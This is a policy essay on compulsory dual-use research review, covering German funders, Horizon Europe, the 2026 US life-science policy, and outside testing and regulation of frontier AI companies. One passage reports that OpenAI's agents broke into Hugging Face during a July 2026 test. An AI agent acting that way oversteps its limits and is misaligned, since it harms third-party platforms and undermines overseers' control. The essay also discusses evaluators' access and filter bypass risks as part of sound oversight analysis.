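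Applicants to the DFG have to attach a KEF's opinion only if their university's internal rules require them to involve the KEF beforehand. Otherwise their own statement is enough, so the DFG enforces only a duty that the university has created. If a university changed "should seek advice" to "must" in its statutes, its researchers would also have to attach the KEF's opinion to their DFG applications. The DFG has some influence on universities too, since TU Chemnitz set up an ad hoc KEF in 2022 in light of the DFG's instructions.

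#### The German research ministry

The federal research ministry has set a stricter condition in calls for international projects on the bioeconomy and quantum technology. Applicants must check for direct or indirect risks that someone could misuse the results to do significant harm. If a risk exists or becomes apparent during the funding period, the applicant must weigh it against the benefits and explain how to reduce it. Including indirect risks would matter considerably for AI, because it would cover the general methods that the DFG's test leaves out.

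Where the institution has a KEF, the applicant must involve it in advance and document the result in the proposal. This is close to a duty to submit, but the wording leaves some doubt about whether it applies to every project or only to those in which the applicant has already found a risk. If it applies only to the latter, the ministry has the same problem as the DFG. The condition also gives researchers at institutions without a KEF an unintended advantage, because they skip a step that their competitors have to take. The ministry could remove this advantage by naming a committee for applicants who have none.

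Under these rules, the KEF's vote does not bind the ministry or the applicant. But a researcher would take a considerable risk by submitting a proposal with a negative vote attached, so the condition probably has more force than its wording suggests. Its main weakness for AI is that the two fields Fritsch and Krätzner-Ebert describe include AI projects only incidentally, for example when a team uses machine learning to study crops.

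#### Horizon Europe

Horizon Europe, the European Union's research programme, goes furthest in combining a broad duty with an outside check. Every applicant must complete an ethics self-assessment that covers possible misuse. *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020* describes the review under the predecessor programme. This review normally followed the scientific evaluation, as at Stanford, and covered all proposals in line for funding. At least two independent experts carried out an ethics screening, and serious or complex cases received a fuller assessment.

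In the Marie Skłodowska-Curie Actions, which pay for researchers' training and mobility, most proposals in line for funding went to those experts automatically. At the European Research Council, which funds individual scientists, internal staff generally first checked whether proposals that raised no immediate ethics issues needed a full screening. In both cases, someone other than the applicant looked for problems, even if the applicant had declared none. Neither the DFG nor the German ministry guarantees such a check.

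The European Commission can write the experts' requirements into the grant agreement, which makes them contractually binding. Resseguier (2024), in *Research Ethics Frameworks for Artificial Intelligence*, cites the scheme as an example of enforceable ethics review, because a project that does not meet the requirements can lose its funding. Resseguier also wants room for open reflection, such as discussions with an expert at several stages of a project, because a list of requirements will not anticipate every problem in a new technology.

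How well this works for dual-use AI is uncertain. The same experts must also consider human participants, animals, personal data and the environment, so misuse may get little of their time. The power to withdraw money helps only if somebody finds out that a team has broken its promises. Fritsch and Krätzner-Ebert expect the successor to Horizon Europe to support more research with dual-use potential, so the review may soon face harder cases.

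#### A British funder that checks institutions

Britain's Economic and Social Research Council (ESRC) sets conditions for institutions as well as projects. Every grant needs at least a light-touch ethics review, according to its *Ethics statement examples*, though applicants do not need a favourable opinion before they apply. Under its *Framework for research ethics*, the council funds only organisations that have processes for following its rules, and it takes part in checks on whether they keep their commitments. It also considers suspending payments or ending a grant if a committee's review shows that the project needs changes so large that it no longer merits support.

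The ESRC funds social science, where ethics committees spend most of their time on the people being studied, but its method would carry over to AI fairly easily. A funder that required every university it supports to have a working dual-use committee would close the loophole in the German ministry's calls. It could also check a few hundred institutions far more easily than many thousands of projects.

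### Work that grant conditions miss

A funding condition applies only to people who want the money. Bernstein and colleagues argue that the Stanford review does not threaten academic freedom, because researchers remain free to use other sources of funding. This defence is reasonable, but it also means that a team that expected trouble could avoid the review by applying to a different funder, accepting money from a company, or doing without a grant.

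AI researchers can do without a grant more easily than researchers in most laboratory sciences. Training a very large model is expensive, but adapting a released model can cost little, and a doctoral student on an ordinary salary may be able to do it unsupervised. The toxic-molecule experiment took less than six hours of computing with software the team already had, so no funder would have seen a proposal for it unless the team had chosen to write one.

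A funded project can drift from the plan that reviewers saw. For example, a group funded to predict side effects might discover halfway through that its model is good at something more dangerous. The German ministry's calls require applicants, at least on paper, to assess any risk that becomes apparent during the funding period. A funder could go further by paying in instalments and asking for a short update on misuse before the last one, ideally before the team releases its code. Funders could also penalise the whole institution, as in American policy on dangerous biology, to give universities a reason to watch their own researchers.

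A university could require consultation on some work that a funder's rule would miss, including unfunded projects, doctoral research and contracts with companies. Its research office would see most external funding agreements before anyone signed them. But the rule would apply only at that university, whereas a national funder can impose the same condition on every university it supports. Neither could cover research that a company carries out with its own staff and money.

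The workload depends largely on how many projects need a full review. Stanford had about 15 panel members for 41 proposals, so each member did roughly five or six readings, which is manageable for busy academics. Bernstein and colleagues, considering growth to 100 or 400 proposals, estimate that faculty would have to read only about half of them if staff or postdoctoral researchers sorted them first. A national funder would receive thousands and would need someone other than the applicant to do a quick first check.

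## The comparison with the life sciences: from advice to penalties

American rules on dangerous biological research are the closest model for compulsory dual-use review. Under a policy of July 2026, anyone who applies for federal life-science money will have to state in writing whether the project could make a pathogen more dangerous, and both the researcher and the university can lose their funding if the answer is false. The US government took more than twenty years to move from advice to penalties, and much of the strictest version has not yet been put into practice.

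### From a list of agents to a ban

In 2004 the US National Research Council, a scientific advisory body, recommended ways to review "experiments of concern" in biology. *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives* (Gillum, Knight and Vogel, 2025) describes how a 2012 policy then set up federal oversight of dual-use research of concern (DURC), and a 2014 policy placed duties on universities and other research institutions.

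The 2014 policy applied to work with any of 15 listed agents and toxins. According to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, it covered such work whoever paid for it, as long as the institution received federal support for life sciences. The institution had to decide whether the experiments were likely to have certain effects, such as making the agent more harmful, and whether that made them DURC. If so, the researcher had to draw up a plan to reduce the risk. In 2017 the White House science office recommended that the responsible government department carry out a further review before agencies funded work on enhanced pathogens that could cause a pandemic.

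A list makes it much clearer who has to ask for a review. Both a laboratory and its university's biosafety officer know if the laboratory keeps Ebola virus. Universities also had committees that could take on the dual-use reviews. NIH issued its first safety guidelines for genetic engineering nearly 50 years ago, according to its *Request for Comment* (2026), and institutions with NIH money for such work need a biosafety committee. These committees already received many of the relevant projects, so the government was adding misuse to an existing system of review.

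A 2024 policy merged the earlier rules into two categories, DURC and research on pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential (West and Bohn, 2025, *NIH's Implementation of the U.S. Government Policy on Dual Use Research*). It was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, but an executive order from President Trump that month led to its replacement. In an *Implementation Update*, NIH withdrew its own rules under the 2024 policy and stopped accepting applications for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which roughly means experiments that make a pathogen more harmful, more transmissible or harder to treat. In June, NIH announced that it would terminate or suspend all existing projects of this kind, without exceptions, and required everyone it funded to check their own work for such projects.

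### What the July 2026 policy requires

The replacement is the US government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July. It drops the list of agents and defines dangerous research by its outcomes. Federal agencies may not fund work with a biological agent that seeks or achieves any of seven outcomes, or runs a substantial risk of achieving one, if the consequences for society could be seriously negative. The seven are:

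- making the agent more harmful, which includes creating mirror organisms (hypothetical life forms built from mirror images of natural molecules)
- weakening immunity or a vaccine against it
- making it resistant to treatment or harder to detect
- making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread
- changing which hosts or tissues it infects
- making a population more susceptible to it
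- recreating an extinct or eradicated agent

A second class, "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research, covers work that could lead to one of these outcomes. Agencies may fund it only after an outside review to check that it is not in the banned class. The policy also bans federal funding for life-science research in countries of concern, or by institutions and individuals of concern abroad. Other foreign work that could threaten public health or security needs a risk assessment first.

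Suppose a university virologist wants NIH money to study how a bat virus might adapt to new hosts. Before applying, the virologist must decide whether the project falls into either class and confirm the answer in writing, even if it is no. The university's designated contact for such research then certifies that the application is accurate, and the university attests that the virologist's answer is correct.

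If the project might fall into either class, the virologist has to work with a university committee, the institutional review entity, on a first analysis of risks and benefits. The committee needs at least five members with relevant expertise and no conflict of interest. If NIH is considering the project for funding, the virologist and the committee prepare a full assessment and a plan to keep the work out of the banned class. Both go to an independent third-party review body. This single panel serves the entire federal government, and its members come from fields including microbiology and law enforcement. It should normally respond within 90 days, or within 30 in urgent cases.

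The panel only makes a recommendation, and NIH decides. Formally, this resembles the Stanford review, where a panel also advises the funder. But NIH may not fund a project in the banned class, however promising, so a finding that the virologist's project belongs there would be very hard to set aside.

After the award, the university's committee must check at least once a year whether the virologist is following the plan. If the work turns out to fall into the banned class, the virologist must stop immediately and notify the committee, the university's contact and NIH within 24 hours. No rule requires similar checks on whether researchers meet a KEF's conditions.

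The policy also provides for checks on researchers who answer no. Funding agencies must look for dangerous projects that applicants failed to declare, and the national panel may audit a random sample of up to a quarter of the negative statements each year. A random audit could help show whether undeclared dangerous projects are rare, which the German surveys cannot. However, the panel does not have to carry one out, and the annual report it must publish covers only its recommendations.

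#### Penalties

A violation can lead to the immediate loss of current federal funding and up to five years of ineligibility for federal life-science funding. Agencies may treat one researcher's violation as the employer's, so the whole university could face these penalties. They apply to deliberately false statements and may also apply to a researcher who fails to recognise and report dangerous work that arose by accident.

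Recipients must also confirm that compliance is "material" to the government's decision to pay, a term from the False Claims Act. Under the Act, anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for federal money can owe three times the government's loss, plus penalties. A law firm's analysis on Mondaq lists this liability among the policy's main enforcement risks. Insiders can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the proceeds, so a laboratory member who knew that a statement was false would have a financial reason to report it. The clause's added effect is uncertain because the Supreme Court held in 2016 that the government cannot make a requirement material just by calling it material.

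#### Where implementation stands

Most of this is not yet in operation. NIH announced the policy on 28 July in its notice *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). Funding agencies had until 17 November, 120 days after the policy's date, to issue guidance to institutions. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of regulatory changes with entries up to 16 November, still listed the NIH requirements as pending. It also showed that the potentially dangerous projects NIH had already identified were still paused. The national panel was due by 18 October, but there was no public sign of it by late November.

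Universities have until 16 January 2027 to set up their committees and appoint a contact. Unless the guidance arrives soon, they will have to do this without knowing how NIH interprets the definitions. For now, the policy's practical effect is a pause on some research, and the new review system has produced no results to assess.

### An AI model trained on biological data

The policy is much more lenient towards purely computational research. It does not prohibit such work, even building software to design new forms of biological agents, unless an entity of concern is involved. The restrictions begin when somebody proposes to use the results to create or modify an actual agent.

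For example, a group at an American university with federal life-science funding might train a model on virus genomes to predict which mutations would help a virus spread.

| Step | Treatment under the 2026 policy |
|---|---|
| Training the model on virus genomes | Not prohibited |
| Using it to design a more transmissible variant | Not prohibited |
| Doing either with a partner in a country of concern, using federal money | Prohibited |
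| Posting the model online | No review; the university has a general duty to avoid releasing information that compromises national security |
| Making the variant in a laboratory with federal money | Prohibited if there is a substantial risk of a listed outcome with serious consequences; otherwise possible after review |
| Making it on campus with private money | Not prohibited; the university must report it to its main federal funder once a year |

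The policy's definition of life sciences research includes bioinformatics, so any application the group made for federal money would presumably need the same written statement as the virologist's. But the definition of dangerous research requires work "with a biological agent", which a file of genome sequences is not. The group could therefore truthfully state that its work fell outside that definition, and pass an audit, even if its model was very good at designing dangerous viruses.

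The toxic-molecule experiment would not be covered, because it was purely computational and because synthetic chemicals of the kind it produced do not count as biological agents.

There is a reasonable case for regulating laboratory work but not design on a computer. A design cannot infect anyone by itself, and turning it into a virus takes skills, equipment and materials, some of which a government can control. Under separate rules that Harvard Medical School summarises, by July 2027 researchers with federal funding must buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from suppliers that comply with a national screening policy. By October 2027, the same will apply to machines that make DNA or RNA.

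However, these controls apply to people with federal grants, and somebody planning an attack is unlikely to apply for one. Releasing the model would help that person, but the policy does not require a review beforehand.

The exemption may not be permanent. The White House science office will convene an interagency group to monitor developments where AI and biology meet, and it must review the whole policy at least every four years. Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks* cites a proposal in *Nature* by Alexander Norman and Dalan Bailey that DURC policies should reflect emerging risks from AI. So far, though, AI developers have no duty to submit anything to the interagency group.

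### Whether compulsory review works in biology

The older American rules ran for about a decade. In *High Risk Research* (2026), the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined reviews under these rules at the Department of Health and Human Services. From December 2017 to June 2024, NIH supported roughly 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year that involved the listed agents. By July 2025 it had referred four projects to the department for the more demanding review. Three became acceptable for funding after they were changed or had parts removed, and the fourth was not funded.

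All four reviews therefore had a recorded result, unlike the KEFs' votes. But four is a small number, and it is as ambiguous as the KEFs' low caseload. The American figures can at least be compared with the number of projects that somebody should have checked, because the list of agents makes it possible to count those projects.

The local committees also had power over funding. NIH officials told GAO that the agency would not fund a proposal without approval from the institution's own committee. It is hard to judge how well the committees used this power, because the department publishes little about the outcomes of its reviews. GAO recommended that it publish more, and the department neither agreed nor disagreed.

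#### The people who run the reviews

Gillum and colleagues brought together 45 biosafety officers, compliance staff and researchers in October 2024 to discuss that year's policy. Most participants supported its aims, but they complained about undefined terms, missing guidance and extra work without extra money. One pointed out that researchers routinely change which hosts a microbe can infect, so the policy, read literally, would cover much of the harmless *E. coli* on campus. The 2026 policy still covers changes to host range, but only where the consequences for society could be serious.

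Another participant expected researchers to become "wordsmiths" who describe their projects so that the rules don't cover them. Heavier penalties could discourage false answers, but they could also give researchers more reason to word their project descriptions so that "no" looks true. Other participants doubted that the policy would make anyone safer and feared that it would mainly produce paperwork.

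These were predictions by invited participants about a policy that never came into force. They are good evidence of where compliance would be difficult, but they do not measure how much risk the policy would have removed.

#### A paper on current safeguards

*Ethical oversight in dual-use research of concern* (2026), published in *Research Ethics*, reaches the harsher conclusion that few if any of the parties responsible for DURC are doing their part, so the research as currently practised may be unethical. Researchers, universities, funders, journals, professional societies and governments should each provide a layer of protection, like slices of Swiss cheese whose holes don't line up. The paper collects published evidence of holes in most of these layers. For instance, few life scientists have biosafety training, few journals have editors with DURC experience, and few universities have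 a committee suited to the task.

The survey of gaps is useful, but the conclusion goes further than the evidence. The paper contains no new data, and it treats the many published proposals for reform as an implicit admission that current risks are unacceptable, although people also propose improvements to systems that work tolerably well. The cheese comparison also fits badly with the paper's claim that a single lapse can undermine the whole framework, since the purpose of having several layers is to protect against the failure of one. The paper appeared in January 2026, between the withdrawal of the 2024 policy and the arrival of its replacement, so it contains little about the new penalties.

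One of its invented cases illustrates a risk of compulsory review. A virologist plans to make a bird flu strain more transmissible with the help of a generative AI model, worries about misuse and submits the project to a university committee. The members, who are short of time and have no training in DURC, approve it without consulting an outside expert. The virologist takes the approval as a sign that the worry was exaggerated. A committee that cannot judge a project may therefore do harm by reassuring the one person who had noticed the danger. The same could easily happen if a university made AI groups consult a committee with no AI expertise.

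#### Complaints of over-reach

The new policy drew immediate objections. The American Society for Microbiology argued that it defines some categories of research so broadly that shutting them down would hamper the response to infectious diseases, as CIDRAP reported in *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins University, thinks the policy is meant to discourage infectious disease research in general. Wain-Hobson, who writes about risky virology for the campaign group Biosafety Now, rejects both complaints, replying that the seven categories largely go back to the 2004 report and that NIH has no reason to discourage research it funds. But some scientists who favour tighter regulation also fear that the vague wording will cause confusion, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen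 Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026).

The critics have a point about the wording. The policy bans research that poses a "substantial risk" of a listed outcome and requires a review if there is only the potential for one. It explains "potential" as a likelihood that experts would consider non-trivial, but it does not define "substantial risk". It also allows potentially dangerous research after a review, yet its definition of the compulsory mitigation plan rules out using the plan to permit such research. With five years of funding at stake, a cautious university may respond to this uncertainty by not applying. Some of the research lost this way would be dangerous, but some could be useful work on vaccines, even though the policy expressly leaves room for medical countermeasures.

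### Private laboratories and the German contrast

The ban depends on federal funding. Institutions without it are only "strongly encouraged" to adopt equivalent procedures and warned that not doing so may affect their eligibility for later grants and contracts. According to the policy, stopping all dangerous gain-of-function research would take further legislation, a point the law firm Jones Day (2026) highlights in its summary. The *Risky Research Review Act* (2025), a bill that reached the full Senate in September 2025, would create a Life Sciences Research Security Board. According to GAO, bills of this type would give a board the power to approve federal funding, which would make its decisions binding but would not cover privately funded work.

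American biosafety rules have the same limit. The current guidelines for work with modified genetic material are a condition of NIH awards and apply only to institutions that NIH supports (NIH, 2026). Their draft replacement would cover many more biohazards, but on the same basis. The main exception is the Federal Select Agent Program, which legally requires laboratories working with some of the most dangerous agents and toxins to register, regardless of who funds the work.

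In Germany, biosafety law binds private firms as well as universities, whether or not they take public money. The Genetic Engineering Act and the Infection Protection Act apply to anyone who does the work they regulate, and the most hazardous genetic engineering needs a permit.

But the German laws mainly concern accidents. An authority considers whether a modified virus could escape or infect the staff, and it may approve a well-contained experiment even if the published results would help an attacker. Misuse remains a matter for the KEFs. The American policy does cover misuse, but unlike German law, it largely leaves out private laboratories.

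### How far the analogy extends to AI

For most of its history, compulsory review in biology relied on lists of named agents. AI methods are too general for an equivalent list, but this difference has narrowed now that the US government has given up its list. A participant in the workshop held by Gillum and colleagues said that people want a list for guidance, but that anything not on it then seems to be allowed. An outcome-based rule avoids that problem but leads to more arguments about what it covers. A legislator could write a similar rule for AI, for example for models that give substantial help with making a toxin, but should expect the same complaints about vagueness.

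Outcomes are also hard to predict in both fields. *Ethical oversight in dual-use research of concern* notes that experts' estimates of the safety risks of the H5N1 bird flu experiments differed by several orders of magnitude. Once an AI model exists, reviewers can at least test it for a dangerous ability without endangering anyone nearby, whereas testing whether a virus has become more transmissible requires making the virus.

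The two fields differ more in how easily officials can control the work physically. Officials can find the laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens, and an order to stop has a clear effect there. Most academic AI projects have no comparable site to inspect. Training the largest models requires data centres, which are easier to find, but companies run most of those projects.

The threat of losing public money would also deter AI researchers less. Five years without federal grants could end a virologist's work, whereas AI researchers can more easily do without them. The workshop participants feared that strict rules would push some biology research abroad, and AI projects are much easier to move.

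Penalties on the institution could make up for part of this. Many American universities depend on federal life-science money whatever their computer scientists do, and the 2026 policy already requires them to look for dangerous biology research on campus that is paid for by funders other than the government. By changing a definition, the government could extend that duty to AI models trained on data about dangerous pathogens and use the same committees, written statements and audits. These projects resemble biology more than the rest of AI does, because the training data are identifiable, the teams often have public life-science funding, and the committee members would understand the biological risk even if they needed help with the software. A general language model, or a program that attacks computer systems, has few of these features.

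## Company laboratories: voluntary outside testing and the laws that may replace it

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google build the most capable AI models with their own employees and money, so no KEF, IRB or grant panel can require them to submit those projects for review. The companies assess their own models and invite outside testers on terms the companies largely set. The European Union can now penalise a developer that neglects its safety duties, but no American federal law obliges a company to let outsiders test a model for misuse.

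Jordan (2019), in *Designing an Artificial Intelligence Research Review Committee*, notes that researchers who skip an IRB's review risk a charge of misconduct, and that journals may refuse or retract their papers. These threats mean little to a company that pays for its own work and need not publish it. Jordan proposed a committee for AI research, modelled mainly on biosafety committees, that would examine riskier projects more closely. American institutions know the format well, since 1,362 biosafety committees had registered with NIH by September 2019, but a company would still need a reason to submit its projects to an AI committee.

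### How companies review themselves

According to the Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of large AI developers, an internal team usually tests first whether a new model has a dangerous capability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and then whether the safeguards against misuse hold. The company decides whether it is "appropriate" to bring in third parties at either stage.

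An internal group may then advise on the release. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, a Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the company's leadership decides, and the board of directors can reverse the decision. This resembles the arrangement at Jülich. The company's reviewers know far more about the model than a university committee could, but they work for a business that falls behind its rivals whenever it delays a release.

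Anthropic has a separate trust that can demand an outside review of the company's risk reports, but as of August 2026 it had not done so, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic uses programs called classifiers to screen conversations and stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The article reports that for eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026, these did not run on the platforms where contractors give feedback on the models. Roughly 50,000 people had access, and they generated about 133 million exchanges. The public knows this because Anthropic disclosed it in its own risk report.

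### One outside review, step by step

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) argues that the company's models are safe enough to use and, in one section, that the risk of a catastrophe from a model automating research and development in any field is very low. This is relevant to misuse because a model that could automate research in any field could presumably automate weapons research.

METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed that section and published its findings in May. According to an appendix in METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic let the reviewers read a draft of an internal review and passages it had redacted from an earlier report, neither of which the public could see. The company also answered more than two dozen questions.

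METR concluded that the section did not adequately support its claim, though the risk itself may still have been very low. The reviewers then updated their assessment to account for changes they expected Anthropic to make to the public report, and promised to update it again if the final wording affected their opinion.

The review apparently led the company to revise its text. But the review came too late to affect the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable model the section covered, which customers had been using since February. Improving the argument in the text also does not necessarily improve the safeguards.

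Like a KEF, METR could not require Anthropic to answer a question, rewrite a paragraph or withdraw a model. But METR published its criticism, whereas a KEF normally sends its vote only to the researchers and their institution. A company that markets its products partly on safety has some reason to respond to a public objection.

SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, works on a subject closer to the toxic-molecule case. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that SecureBio published a pilot review of the same February report and is now examining the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August edition. In its published principles, SecureBio asks developers for a model as close as possible to the release version, and for one without safety filters, because an attacker might find a way around them. If its access was too limited,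 it says so in its report. Developers may have confidential business information redacted, but not unfavourable results. SecureBio can decline an evaluation if the protections against harmful use of its tests are inadequate, but it cannot require a developer to undergo one.

Anthropic also decides which risks outsiders examine before a release. For Claude Mythos 5.1, it let third parties review a near-final version for several kinds of risk, including autonomous behaviour, but disclosed no outside assessment of chemical or biological risks. Its own judgement of those risks relied heavily on a few human experts.

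### Who decides what outsiders see and publish

Since October 2026, Anthropic has sorted its outside evaluators into three tiers. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they may challenge in public. Those in the highest tier, of which METR is the only member, also get roughly the same access as an employee.

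SecureBio is in the lowest tier. Its principles commit it to controlling its own reports, but for now it has accepted terms that fit this commitment poorly. Anthropic has said that it will consider giving SecureBio wider rights after the current review. Until then, readers cannot be sure that SecureBio had no criticisms of an Anthropic model just because its report contains none.

METR's terms are much better. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that six METR staff have Anthropic computers, office space and access to internal tools. Anthropic's employees may talk to them as they would to a colleague, except about customer data, legally privileged material and the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto a publication, but it can require redactions in narrow categories defined beforehand. METR may state publicly whether it thinks the redactions were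 justified.

Anthropic compares this to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. METR has similar access, but it is there at Anthropic's invitation and lacks the examiners' authority. Bank examiners work for a public body that the bank did not choose and cannot send away, and that body can order the bank to change what it does.

These terms are also very new. On 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control over outside reports, according to two people who spoke to Reuters for The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Anthropic replied that this description did not fit all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval rights over full reports. One contract that Reuters saw barred the evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. By 8 October, the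 talks between Anthropic and some evaluators had apparently progressed.

The companies have good reason to be cautious, because an evaluator who learns how a model was trained could take that knowledge to a competitor, and some details would help attackers. But the same details can determine how dangerous the model is, so a company that defines what counts as confidential can limit what the public learns about the risk.

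During a test in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to РБК-Україна's *Контроль замість безпеки*, which cites Reuters, OpenAI changed the structure, tone and emphasis of the report on the incident while it was being prepared, and removed non-public data. The researchers said the main findings had survived. More than 200 scientists and researchers have since signed an open letter calling for independent reviews, broad access to models and protection for evaluators against retaliation.

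Voluntary testing can still be extensive. Four of the largest developers, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which examined the risks from the companies' own internal use of AI. METR reports that it had more access to non-public information, and more editorial independence, than in earlier work of this kind. But any of the four companies could decline the next assessment, and a company with something to hide would have the strongest reason to do so.

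### What governments can require today

Current legal measures differ on whether a company must take part in an assessment and what it risks by ignoring the result.

| Measure | Must the company take part? | What happens if it ignores the findings? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, for general-purpose models with systemic risk | The European Commission can fine it and have the model restricted or withdrawn |
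| EU Code of Practice | No, but signatories commit to outside evaluation in most cases | It loses a convenient way to show that it complies with the Act |
| US executive order of June 2026 | No | The order sets no penalty |
| US export controls | Yes, once the Commerce Department applies them | Breaching them can be a crime, but they do not provide for a misuse review |
| White House accord of September 2026 | No, but six companies have promised to | No legal penalty |
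| California's SB 53 | It must publish a safety framework and follow it; outside testing is optional | A civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it breaks its own framework |

#### The AI Act and the Code of Practice

The AI Act exempts research before a model reaches the market. After that, it places the heaviest duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The law presumes a model has such risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Since August 2025 these providers have had to test their models, including by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour. They must also reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

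The Act allows a provider to do this testing itself. Signatories to the Code of Practice, a voluntary document from July 2025, commit to having qualified independent evaluators examine their models as well, unless the model is about as safe as one already assessed or they have searched for an evaluator and found none. They also agree to give evaluators "appropriate" access, but the Code does not explain what that means in practice. Companies can decline to sign, as Meta did in 2025, and show by other means that they meet their duties under the Act.

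Neither text makes an outside evaluator's findings binding on the company, but the findings matter because signatories must report to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has had the power to demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require the provider to reduce a risk or take the model off the market. A provider that refuses access or disobeys can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

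This is the only system in force that addresses both the duty to take part and the lack of enforcement for the largest models. How well it works depends on whether the AI Office can recognise a bad assessment. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, published in October 2026, identifies three obstacles:

- Providers use different methods, baselines and reporting formats. If one company compares its model's help with what a novice could find online, and another compares it with a textbook, the Office cannot easily tell which model is more dangerous.
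- Most evaluations cover the ordinary public version. Some companies also run trusted access programmes, which can change a model's risk considerably, and these receive less consistent attention.
- The Office can see little of how a company responds when a worrying result appears, before or after release.

GovAI makes nine recommendations. The most useful for enforcement is that companies should tie each capability threshold to a specific response. A company that had promised to withhold a model if it reached a certain score would find it hard to treat that score as just one consideration among many. Providers now have wide discretion over how they evaluate biological risks and what they report.

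The Code could also go out of date. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's AI Act website, experts who helped draft the safety chapter asked the Commission to review it regularly, for example every two years. Two years is a long time between reviews of technical guidance when companies replace their models every few months.

#### The June order and the export controls

Buchanan's *AI Legislative Status* dates the US federal testing scheme to Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. Under the order, developers can let the government examine advanced models for up to 30 days before release. Taking part is voluntary, and the order explicitly creates no licensing requirement.

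Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. At the government's request, OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6. An October analysis in Lawfare called the result a licensing system in practice. That description seems fair, because a company that has seen the government take a competitor's product off the market will hesitate to decline a voluntary test.

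Export controls are still a poor substitute for a review. They let the government stop a model without requiring anyone to test it first or publish the reasons. Companies therefore don't know which test results would lead to a ban, and the public cannot judge whether the danger justified one.

In a policy framework of June 2026, Anthropic called on the government to require testing, outside evaluators and disclosure for certain catastrophic risks, including biological weapons and cyberattacks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that the government should be able to block a deployment. The commentary *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone* quotes him on this and objects that the company's claims about biological risk go beyond its public evidence and could lead to onerous regulation.

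#### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia, along with OpenAI's president and Elon Musk for xAI, signed an accord with President Trump. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists the accord's four layers: controls on models during training and use, an internal team to check the controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that receives their reports. The controls should cover biological, chemical and cybersecurity threats.

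On paper, the accord goes much further than a KEF consultation, because the board committee must ensure that the company fixes the problems the auditor finds. But the accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it morally binding, and Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) treats it as a turn towards corporate self-policing after the June order. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that there is also no government-appointed auditor and no common testing method. A company may therefore pick a lenient auditor and agree on a narrow task.

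After a meeting on 3 December, the White House announced that the companies would form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. They also committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 and will aim for their board committees to meet by then, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. It will be easy to check whether each company has hired an auditor, but it matters more whether the auditors can publish their findings, and the announced milestones do not settle that.

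#### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the best-known state law on the most capable models. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train a model with more than 10^26 operations. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it, report critical safety incidents to the state, and protect employees who raise concerns. Before releasing a new model, they must also disclose to what extent they used outside evaluators, though they can comply by disclosing that they used none.

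The state can penalise a company for breaking its own framework, so a developer that had promised to act on an outside review might face a fine if it ignored one. The risk of a penalty also gives companies a reason to promise less. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* nevertheless describes an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks among regulators in several places. New York and Illinois also have frontier safety laws.

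### Three proposals in Congress

As of 4 December 2026, members of Congress had made three major proposals to replace voluntary testing with legal duties, but none had become law. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsor or form | Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan | Senator Adam Schiff | Discussion draft with one Republican backer |
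| Who must submit, and to whom | Frontier developers, to independent organisations that the government licenses | Developers of advanced models, to the regulator before release | Developers, to government evaluators inside the company |
| Who can block | The commerce secretary, if there is an "imminent catastrophic risk" | The regulator, by refusing approval | The government, which could also limit how fast capabilities grow |

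The details of the FRONTIER Act come from the version its sponsors introduced in July. Developers would also have to publish information about their models, plan for severe risks and report incidents (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). A company that disobeyed an order could face civil or criminal penalties, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Licensing the assessors would address part of the problem at Anthropic and OpenAI, because the government would decide who was competent to examine the companies.

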